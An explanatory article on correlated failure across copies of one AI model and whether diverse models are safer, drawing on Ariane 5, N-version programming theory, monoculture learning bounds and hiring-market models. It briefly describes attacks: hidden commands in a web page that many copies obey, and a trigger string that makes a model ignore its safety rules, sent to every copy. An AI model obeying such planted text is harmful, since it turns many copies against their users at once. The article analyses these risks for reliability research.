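# Correlated failure across copies of one AI model, and whether deliberately diverse models would be safer

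## What copies of one model share, and how joint failure is measured

Correlated failures happen together more often than independent failures would. Engineers also call this common-mode failure. It is a concern for artificial intelligence because companies that offer a language model usually run many copies of it at once, all using the same learned numbers. The problem is older than language models. A well-documented case is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

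The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, each using gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer to measure the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a standby, which the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the two units as identical in hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the standby's software tried to convert a 64-bit number, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit integer. The number was too large to fit, so the conversion raised an error and the unit shut down, as its specification required. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit hit the same error and shut down too. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles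 as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The Board describes the "switch-off of two still healthy critical units" and traces the decision to shut down on any error to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults, against which an identical spare works well. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number being converted small. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion routine had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it running for commonality with the older rocket.

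A standby with separately written software might have survived, but the team writing it would have worked from the same specification, which left out the Ariane 5 trajectory.

### Weights, copies and outputs

A language model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A copy is one running instance of the model. All copies have identical weights, so a defect in the weights is a shared flaw, present in every copy.

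Copies still behave differently because each has its own instructions and inputs. One might answer an airline's customers while another reviews computer code. The software also normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two copies given the same instructions and question can diverge at any word. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one.

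The same model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one openly available model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. Computers round off long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the number of requests the server is handling in the same batch. When the team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

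For joint failure, where the answers diverged matters more than the count of 80. The first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, were the same every time. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Had the weights encoded a wrong date with the same confidence, all 1,000 answers would have given it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of such variation across several kinds of chip, helps explain this. It found that models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to small numerical differences. Random sampling also rarely changes a confident answer, since a token with a 99.9% probability is nearly always drawn. Randomness therefore makes copies differ mainly where the model is unsure, and they will usually share its confident errors.

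Two systems with the same model name are not necessarily copies, because their weights may differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may change the version behind a model name without saying so. An audit's findings apply to the weights the auditor examined and may not apply to whatever runs under that name a month later.

### The appeal of uniformity

When copies have identical weights, one audit covers all of them, and so does one repair. The repairs after Flight 501 are an example. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, lists the corrections to the inertial system, which included switching off the needless routine after lift-off and no longer halting the processor when it detects a fault. The same corrections worked for both units. If the units had run different programs, the engineers would have had to examine both, and fixing one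 would not have changed the other.

Quality also favors using a single model. If one model is the best available, an operator who picks a second for variety picks a worse one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and allows that this algorithm may well be more accurate, case by case, than what each would otherwise use. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a region that grows a single crop. Similarly, when a shared algorithm meets conditions it handles badly, everyone who relies on it gets the bad result at once.

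### Three causes of joint failure

Copies of one model can fail together because of a flaw in the weights they share. For example, the model may have learned something false, or a particular string of words may make it ignore its safety rules. A model with different weights may not have that flaw, so running different models can help.

Copies of one model can also fail together because something is wrong in the instructions or environment they share. For example, an operator's standing instructions might give the wrong dosage limit for a drug, or all the copies might consult a database that somebody has corrupted. Every copy then goes wrong even though its weights are not at fault. A different model given the same bad information might notice the error, but it can't be relied on to do so. The remedy is a second source of information, or instructions that a second person has written or checked.

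Copies can also fail together in a third way, through an outage at a shared supplier. If the data centre loses power or the company hosting the model suspends the service, all the copies stop. A different model on the same servers would stop too, but copies of the same model at a second host would keep running. In practice, a second model often comes from another developer with its own servers, so an operator who buys it also gets protection against outages. The operator could get that protection by running the original model on separate servers, without having a second model to audit.

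Some failures fall into more than one of these categories. Suppose an attacker hides commands in a web page that thousands of copies will read. The text is part of the environment, but whether a copy obeys it depends on the weights. Removing the commands would prevent the failure, and switching to a different model might too.

### Ten thousand copies

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. On average, 100 copies fail per day, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Between 80 and 120 copies therefore fail on about 19 days in 20. The chance that more than 200 fail on a given day is below one in a million billion, so 300 spare copies would almost certainly be enough to cover a day's failures.

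Now suppose that copies never fail individually, but each day there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes all of them fail. The expected number of failures per day is still 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, but the actual number is always either 0 or 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 995. The 300 spares don't help, because they have the same weights and fail too.

How much worse a shared flaw is depends on whether failures do more harm when they happen together. If the copies sort documents, and each misfiled document does the same harm whatever happens to the others, both operators suffer the same harm on average. The shared flaw is far worse if the copies are meant to check one another's work, or if the people depending on them can absorb a hundred failures in a day but not ten thousand. It also gives less warning, because the operator with independent failures sees about a hundred a day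 and can study them, while the operator with the shared flaw may see none until the day everything fails.

However, a single audit can reduce the risk for every copy in the second case, because the 1% is the chance that they all share one defect. If the audit would find that defect nine times in ten, and the defect were then repaired, the chance would fall from 1% to 0.1% for all 10,000 copies.

A shared flaw makes copies fail together only if they encounter its trigger at the same time. This happened on Ariane 5 flight 501, where both inertial reference units were measuring the same velocity at the same moment. If 10,000 copies each handle one request from unrelated customers, and one request in a hundred triggers the flaw, about 100 copies fail, and the failures look independent. The failure becomes widespread when a single event gives all the copies the same triggering input, or when an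 attacker who has found the trigger sends it to every copy.

### Error correlation and the effective number

Real copies fall somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence, and the usual measure of where is the error correlation, written ρ. Give two systems the same set of questions and write down, for each system, a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. The error correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists. If the systems are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the questions, then

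ρ = (share on which both are wrong − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two systems are each wrong on 30% of the questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of the questions and the error correlation ρ is 0. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, both are wrong on 30% and ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.70, both are wrong on 23.7%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about four times in five.

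With more than two systems, ρ is averaged over all pairs. When correlation is high, the systems all get the same question right, or all get it wrong, more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 questions and found 51 that all nine got wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

The effective number turns ρ into a count of how many independent systems a correlated group is worth. Kohli takes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on survey sampling. It rests on how averaging works. If N systems have independent errors, averaging their answers divides the variance of the error by N, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Errors that coincide do not cancel, and with correlation ρ between every pair the variance of the average is larger than in the independent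 case by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The group therefore does only as well as a smaller number of independent systems:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ = 0.70 between copies of one small model. Ten such copies are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent ones. More copies hardly help. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.70 no number of copies is worth more than 1/0.70, about 1.43. The formula gives these values for other group sizes and correlations:

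| Copies running | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 1.42 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 5.0 | 1.43 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | none | 100 | 5 | 1.43 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.01 makes almost no difference in a group of ten, but in the fleet of 10,000 it raises the standard deviation of daily failures from about 10 to about 100. A correlation this small is also hard to detect, because a test with 1,000 questions estimates the correlation of a single pair only to within about 0.03 either way. A fleet operator could therefore measure a ρ indistinguishable from zero and still face the larger variation in failures.

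The formula assumes that every pair of systems is equally correlated. Kohli checked this for the nine models with a second method that does not need the assumption, and the two results nearly matched. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula describes the average of standardized errors, and gives the variance of the plain average only if all the systems have equally variable errors. Within those limits, the formula is a useful correction when counting votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models with an average ρ of 0.206 judged the same material. A statistical test that treated their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.206, or about 2.85.

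The effective number is a poor guide to disasters, because ρ describes pairs of copies and a disaster involves all of them. Two fleets of 10,000 copies can have the same average failure rate of 1% and the same ρ of about 0.01 but very different worst cases. In one fleet, each copy has a 2% chance of failing on half of the days and no chance on the others, so on any day either about 200 copies fail or none do. In the other, copies fail independently at a rate of just under 1%, except on one day in 10,000, when they all fail.

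## Probability models of why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

A single number such as ρ does not record how the chance of failure varies from one situation to the next. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) raised this objection about N-version programming, in which teams separately write several programs from one specification and the programs vote on each answer. The paper showed that these programs won't necessarily fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Engineers were tempted to assume they would because the method came from hardware, where duplicate parts tend to wear out at different times.

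### Why separate development does not make failures independent

The model has two random draws. One picks an input x, with probability equal to how often that input occurs in use. The other picks a program from all those that programmers might write to the specification. θ(x) is the proportion of these programs that fail on x, and so the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ the difficulty function, because the more programs fail on an input, the harder that input is.

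Now draw two programs separately. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because neither team's work affected the other's. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs:

chance that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how widely θ spreads around its average. E[θ] is the failure rate of an average version, so E[θ]² is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. Var(θ) is the amount by which the actual joint failure rate exceeds that prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that occurs in use, so separately built versions fail independently only if all those inputs are equally hard.

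Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random, then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The results are correlated because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin influences the other.

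A failure is also evidence that the input is hard. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely than usual to fail. For software, the equivalent of bad conditions is a hard input, such as, in Littlewood's example, the stream of readings that a flight-control program receives during a landing in severe wind shear.

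A low failure rate does not make failures independent. The excess of joint failures over what independence predicts depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs, so programs that almost never fail may still fail together in most cases where one of them fails.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. A randomly built version fails on each hard input with probability 0.5 and never fails on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.005. Two identical copies that respond deterministically always fail on the same inputs, so they fail together with probability 0.005. Two separately built versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025. Two versions that failed independently would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. Building the second version separately therefore halves the rate of joint failure, but the rate is still 100 times higher than it would be if the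 versions failed independently. The error correlation falls from 1 to about 0.5.

### Different methods with different hard inputs

If the trouble is that everyone finds the same inputs hard, an obvious response is to make the teams work differently. Project managers might require different programming languages or different ways of testing, a practice that engineers call forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover it. Each development method now has its own population of programs and its own difficulty function, θA or θB. For one version from each method,

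chance that both fail = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, forced diversity can in principle make joint failures rarer than independence predicts. In the example, suppose that 1% of inputs are also hard under a second method, but none of these are hard under the first. A version from one method and a version from the other then never fail together. The covariance is −0.000025, which cancels the joint failure rate that independence predicts.

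Doing better than independence matters less here than it may seem, because it removes only the last 25 joint failures per million inputs. Reducing the overlap between the two sets of hard inputs has already removed nearly 2,500 by the time the two versions fail independently.

Negative covariance is also hard to find. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions for two sets of experimental data. It was positive for the programs from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, which tested whether separately written versions fail independently, and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

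Forced diversity can still help when the covariance is positive. The average of θA × θB is at most halfway between the averages of θA² and θB², because the difference is half the average of (θA − θB)², which cannot be negative. If the two methods would give equally good same-method pairs, a mixed pair is therefore at least as good as either, and better if the difficulty functions differ. Littlewood and Miller also show that, when one working version is enough, a group of five versions built with three equally good methods, A, B and C, is better if the methods are spread evenly (AABBC) than if they are split AAABC.

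These results require methods of equal quality. Suppose method A fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of inputs and never elsewhere. Method B fails most often on other inputs, but it is worse overall and fails with probability 0.2 on A's hard inputs. Two A versions fail together on 100 inputs per million, while an A and a B fail together on 200, even though the mixed pair is more diverse. An operator who pairs the best language model with a weaker one runs the same risk. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to neural networks and gives equal quality as one of the conditions under which diverse design choices lead to fewer common failures.

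Testing can also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. For example, if the same tests check both versions, the remaining failures are those the tests miss in both.

### Groups that vote

A pair in which either version is enough gets the most out of diversity, because it fails only if both versions do. Under majority voting, a group fails whenever more than half of its versions fail. In the example with 1% hard inputs, the number of failures per million inputs depends heavily on which rule applies:

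| Versions | Both of two fail | All ten fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical deterministic copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Separately built, one method | 2,500 | about 10 | 5,000 |
| Independent failures | 25 | practically 0 | 75 |
| Two methods, no shared hard inputs | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

The last row assumes that versions are split evenly between the two methods, except in the group of three, which has two versions from one method and one from the other.

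A majority vote of three separately developed versions is no more reliable than a single version, because on a hard input each version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority. If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, voting makes failure more likely. For instance, if 60% fail, a single version is wrong with probability 0.6 and a majority of three with probability 0.648. The majority's probability of being wrong approaches 1 as the group grows. The same would be true of language models voting on a question that most models get wrong.

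Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, using a hypothetical distribution because they had little data. About 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions voting would fail about 100 times less often than one, while the formula that assumes independent failures predicts more than 100,000 times less often. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, where that formula predicts 5.

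Littlewood and colleagues warn that these results are averages over all the programs that teams might write. A particular pair may do much better or worse than average, and nobody can estimate θ for a new project without building many versions of the same program. The models show which arrangements tend to be better, but finding a given system's failure rate still requires testing it. Researchers still use the models for such comparisons. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, takes its theory from both models.

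### Copies that sample at random

The example treated copies as deterministic, but copies of a language model usually sample their outputs at random. Let φ(w, x) be the chance that a copy with weights w fails on input x. For a deterministic copy, φ is 0 or 1, while for a copy that samples it can also be anything in between.

Training is partly random. For example, repeating it with the same method but a different random starting point gives different weights. The difficulty θ(x) is then the average of φ(w, x) over all the weights that the same method might produce.

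Take two copies with the same weights w, both given input x. They draw their tokens separately, so the chance that both fail is φ(w, x)². Averaged over training runs, this is

θ(x)² + Var_w(φ(w, x)),

where Var_w is the variance across training runs. Two separately trained models have different weights, so their chance of failing together is θ(x)². On any input, then, the copies' joint failure rate exceeds that of separately trained models by exactly the variance of φ across training runs. The algebra is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, with the weights taking the place of the input as the thing that both versions share.

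Averaging over inputs as well gives the whole joint failure rate for a pair of copies:

E[θ]² + Var(θ) + E[Var_w(φ)].

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second comes from inputs that are hard for the training method in general, and the third from accidents of the particular training run. Replacing one copy with a model trained separately by the same method removes only the third term. To reduce the second term, the operator needs a model whose training method makes different inputs hard.

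How much retraining helps depends on how the failure chance of 0.5 on hard inputs arises. If copies are deterministic, half of the training runs produce weights that always fail on a given hard input and half produce weights that never do. The variance in failure chance across runs is then 0.25, and two copies fail together at a rate of 0.005, twice the rate for two separately trained models. If every run instead produces a model that fails at random half the time, the variance is zero and two copies fail together at a rate of 0.0025, the same as two separately trained models. If half of the runs give a failure chance of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and the copies' rate is 0.0041.

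Retraining helps with confident errors that copies share if other training runs would have got the answer right. If every run learns the same falsehood with the same confidence, φ is always 1, the variance is zero, and a retrained model fails exactly as the copies do.

A developer can estimate φ for one model by asking it the same question many times. The variance across training runs is much harder to measure because it requires training the model several times, which is expensive for a large model.

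### Several models from one dataset

Someone who wants several different models may have only one dataset to train them on. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how far models trained on the same data can avoid failing on the same cases. In one example, several banks train their models on the same records, and one mistake may lead all of them to reject the same loan applicant. This is a form of the algorithmic monoculture that Kleinberg and Raghavan had studied in hiring. The theorems cover classifiers that answer yes or no, so the bounds do not apply to language models. The paper leaves text generation to future work.

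The conjunctive error is the chance that all k models are wrong about the same applicant. The benchmark is k models that each learn from a separate dataset. If a model trained on a random dataset is wrong about a given applicant with probability q, k such models are all wrong with probability qᵏ. When the models share one dataset, the result depends on where the errors come from. Some come from randomness in the training algorithm, such as its random starting point, and a fresh run may avoid them. Others come from the dataset, and every model trained on it is likely to repeat them.

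For errors due to randomness in training, Cohen and colleagues show that repeated runs on one dataset can work well if the algorithm is replicable. An algorithm is replicable if, using the same random numbers on two datasets from the same population, it nearly always gives the same answer about a given person. Its runs on one dataset can still be diverse, because each run uses different random numbers.

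The proof uses a table for a single applicant. Each row is a possible set of random numbers, each column is a possible dataset, and each cell records whether the resulting model is right. Because the algorithm is replicable, most rows have nearly the same entry all the way across. A row that is mostly wrong has errors in more than half its cells, so if a share q of all cells are wrong, at most 2q of the rows can be mostly wrong. In most columns, few cells differ from the usual entry in their row. More precisely, for at least a share 1 − √η of datasets, no more than √η of the cells do. On any of those datasets, a run with fresh random numbers is wrong with probability at most 2q + √η. The chance that k runs are all wrong is then at most

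(2q + √η)ᵏ.

The theorem requires q to be below one half. If q = 0.05 and η = 0.01, then for at least 90% of datasets, five models trained on the same data are all wrong about the applicant with probability at most 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The theorem gives no bound for the remaining datasets, which may be up to 10% of the total. By comparison, one model copied five times would be wrong with probability 0.05 on average, and five models trained on separate datasets would all be wrong with probability about 0.0000003.

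Replicability also requires many training examples, and the number grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/η², a factor of 10,000 at η = 0.01. Five separate datasets would take only five times as many examples as one. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless there is some other reason to want a replicable algorithm.

Extra training runs can't be relied on to fix errors caused by missing data. Suppose a small group of qualified applicants makes up 0.1% of the population, and a model could learn that its members qualify only from examples of them. A dataset of 1,000 people has no members of the group with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Every model trained on a dataset with no members of the group may reject the whole group. The dataset would need about 4,600 people to bring the chance of missing the group below 1%, and about 13,800 to bring it below one in a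 million.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. For some learning problems, reducing the joint error on some case to γ requires increasing the data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ), whatever the algorithm. Adding models does not remove this requirement unless there are enough of them to cover the unseen cases by guessing. They conclude that learning cannot, in general, make models' errors independent when the models lack the necessary information.

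When no more data is available, splitting the existing data between two models may still help. Cohen and colleagues draw on a 2024 result by Aden-Ali and colleagues about learners that pick a rule fitting all of their training examples. Training one model on each half of the data can give a lower joint error than training one model on all of it and using that model twice, and the advantage grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The result assumes that some rule available to the learner is exactly right. Otherwise, both models may make the same mistakes because neither can represent the truth.

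Models can also share an earlier stage, when several start from one pretrained network (a "backbone") and each then receives its own further training. Cohen and colleagues show that, if the further training runs are independent, sharing a backbone can raise but never lower the average joint error compared with giving each model its own, because the models then share a random draw, as copies do. If half of all possible backbones lead to a 0.9 chance of error on some input and the other half to a 0.1 chance, ten models with separate backbones all fail on it about 0.1% of the time, while ten with a shared backbone all fail about 17% of the time.

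## Models of many decision-makers relying on one algorithm

Counting joint failures is enough when one operator runs all the systems, but the systems often belong to competing organisations, such as firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm will probably pick the system that is most accurate for its own purposes. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that these choices may not produce good decisions overall, even if the shared algorithm has no particular flaw and encounters no unusual conditions.

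### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but the firms can only estimate that value. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, who works independently of the other firm's, or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes its top-ranked candidate, and the second takes the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available.

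Suppose there are three candidates, worth 1, ½ and 0. The Mallows model, one standard way to describe fallible rankings, makes a ranking φ times less likely for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking. Let φ be 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.5% of the time.

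If each firm uses its own evaluator, the first hire is worth 0.714 on average and the second 0.527, a total of 1.241. If both use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 0.733 and the second 0.500, a total of 1.233. The first firm gains from the algorithm's better ranking, but the second loses more because it no longer has an independent ranking. When the first firm overlooks the best candidate, a second firm with its own evaluator hires her 73% of the time, compared with 68% for one that works down the shared ranking.

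Both firms would still choose the algorithm. Since each is equally likely to go first, a firm's hire is worth the following on average:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| The algorithm | 0.636 | 0.617 |

Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each gets 0.617, less than the 0.621 it had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. The firms' combined total is highest, at 1.251, when one uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator, but the firm with the evaluator would then gain by switching.

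The example works only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator. Above it, the algorithm's better ranking makes up for the lost second opinion.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for evaluators of any accuracy, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking is worth more, on average, than the runner-up on the same ranking. In other words, the firm hiring second must prefer a new, independent ranking to reusing the first firm's. The other condition is that the second firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate ranking leaves better candidates behind.

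Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if the errors in their estimated values follow a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates and Laplace errors where the second firm does better by reusing its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model of rankings, sharing makes no difference and each firm should use the best ranking available. Whether sharing does harm therefore depends on the pattern of errors, which a firm choosing a product is unlikely to know.

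The losses in their examples are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowers total quality by about 4%. In a case with three firms and four candidates, it lowers the value of the average hire from 0.552 to 0.551. They can construct cases in which the shared algorithm turns a positive total into a negative one, but they don't estimate how common large losses are. A small, steady loss would also be hard to notice because it involves no sudden failure.

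### Measuring whether the same people fail everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the quality of hires, which matters to firms. The applicants' side is the subject of work by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, who introduced the term outcome homogenization. It means that the same people get a bad outcome from every system they meet. They call it a systemic failure when one person fails with all the systems, and they measure homogenization as a ratio:

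homogenization = share of people who fail with every system / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are the failure rates of the k systems. The bottom line is the share of people who would fail everywhere if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, independence predicts that 1% will get a wrong refusal from both. If 4% do, the ratio is 4.

Bommasani and colleagues divide by the expected rate so that high accuracy does not hide the people whom every system fails. The failure rates limit how high the ratio can go, so it still needs to be read alongside them. Two identical systems that each fail 10% of people have a ratio of 10, the highest possible at that failure rate, while two identical systems that each fail 0.5% have a ratio of 200. A ratio of 10 therefore means complete overlap at a 10% failure rate but only slight overlap at 0.5%.

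To test whether sharing components raises the ratio, they first looked at training data. One dataset described 1,000 German credit contracts, and another held US census survey records on 3.6 million people. For each dataset they trained several models to predict different things about the same person, such as whether someone had a job, a low income or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same sample of people or each on its own sample of the same size. They repeated this with four kinds of model and averaged each result over 25 runs.

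Models trained on the same sample generally had a higher homogenization ratio than models trained on different samples, though in some runs the ratios were equal or the order was reversed. Error rates were almost the same in both cases, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. The gap closed as the samples grew, which fits the finding by Cohen and colleagues that models trained on one dataset tend to repeat errors caused by what the dataset lacks. Homogenization was also much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so checking only racial groups would have missed most of it.

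Bommasani and colleagues then tested foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. For images, they used CLIP, a model trained on pictures with text, and adapted it to detect whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings or a necklace. They compared three methods: training a new model from scratch, training only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP, and further training all of CLIP's weights. The models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, even though they shared no weights and the researchers had expected more sharing to mean more homogenization. The researchers conjecture that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others.

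Of the two methods that used CLIP, the one that left its weights unchanged gave more homogeneous results, as expected. The same was true of the language model RoBERTa, which was adapted to four tasks such as classifying film reviews and news articles. But a third method tested on RoBERTa changed less than 0.1% of the weights and gave results about as homogeneous as retraining all of them. The proportion of weights that two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail the same people.

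These experiments provide little evidence about exact copies, because the models had different tasks and nearly always had some weights of their own. They are more relevant to companies that each adapt the same foundation model for their own purposes. Whether those companies end up with the same failures depends on how they adapt it.

### Exclusion from every opportunity

A ratio above 1 does not establish whether anyone has been wronged. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, begin with a manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary, in the sense that it does not serve the firm's aims, but they argue that it does not normally wrong the applicants it excludes. Those applicants can try other managers, whose arbitrary rules are different.

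Every hiring system misjudges some qualified people, and if a whole sector replaces its managers' separate judgments with one algorithm, the same people lose most of their opportunities. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong lies in this uniformity. The usual fairness tests don't rule it out, because an algorithm can have equal error rates for men and women and still reject the same individuals everywhere. Creel and Hellman propose disrupting the uniformity, for example by adding some randomness to the algorithm's decisions. Such uniformity is plausible, since they report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies use HireVue's screening product.

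Field data on applicants and commercial systems give some evidence of how often such exclusion happens. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) also raises an objection in principle. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too, however the firms rank them.

Suppose ten firms have 500 places in total for 1,000 applicants, and each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a bar. For simplicity, assume the scores are random. If the firms share one score for each applicant, the same people clear the bar at every firm, so half the applicants must clear it to fill the places. If each firm scores applicants independently, each applicant has ten chances, so only 6.7% need to clear the bar at any one firm (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Either way, 500 people go without a job, because sharing the score makes rejections coincide but also lowers the bar.

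Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out on a job. In Peng and Garg's model, a firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. When the firms score separately, an applicant gets a job if the highest of their many scores is high enough. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are with a normal distribution, then with enough firms the highest scores rank applicants almost exactly by true value, and nearly all the jobs go to the best applicants. When the firms share an algorithm, each applicant has only one error, so some strong applicants get no job because their error happened to be unfavorable. This result holds even if the firms' own scores are less accurate than the algorithm's.

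Peng and Garg later showed that this result reverses if large errors are common (described in Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). With many firms, every applicant then has the same chance of a job, whatever their value.

Some applicants are better off under a shared algorithm. In the model, an offer from one firm means an offer from all, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Submitting more applications gives no advantage, which Peng and Garg see as a benefit for people who can't afford many. They cite US college admissions in 2021–2022, when applicants who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. But a good applicant whom the algorithm undervalues can't improve their chances by applying to more firms either, which is close to Creel and Hellman's complaint. Peng and Garg rebut the claim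 that sharing an algorithm excludes more people, but they leave open whether it excludes people who have a stronger claim to a job.

Hedden and Raghavan defend shared algorithms more broadly. One objection they consider is that a single algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. If 100 candidates apply to 90 firms with one job each, and every firm uses the same algorithm, a group of ten misses out entirely only if it fills the last ten places in the ranking. If the firms use 90 different algorithms, the group can miss out without every algorithm ranking it last. Even a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job, if each algorithm ranks a different candidate first.

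Whether sharing one algorithm or using different ones is worse for groups therefore depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one is certain to exclude a group, while using different ones may not. If none is that biased, sharing one cannot exclude a whole group of ten, but using different ones still might.

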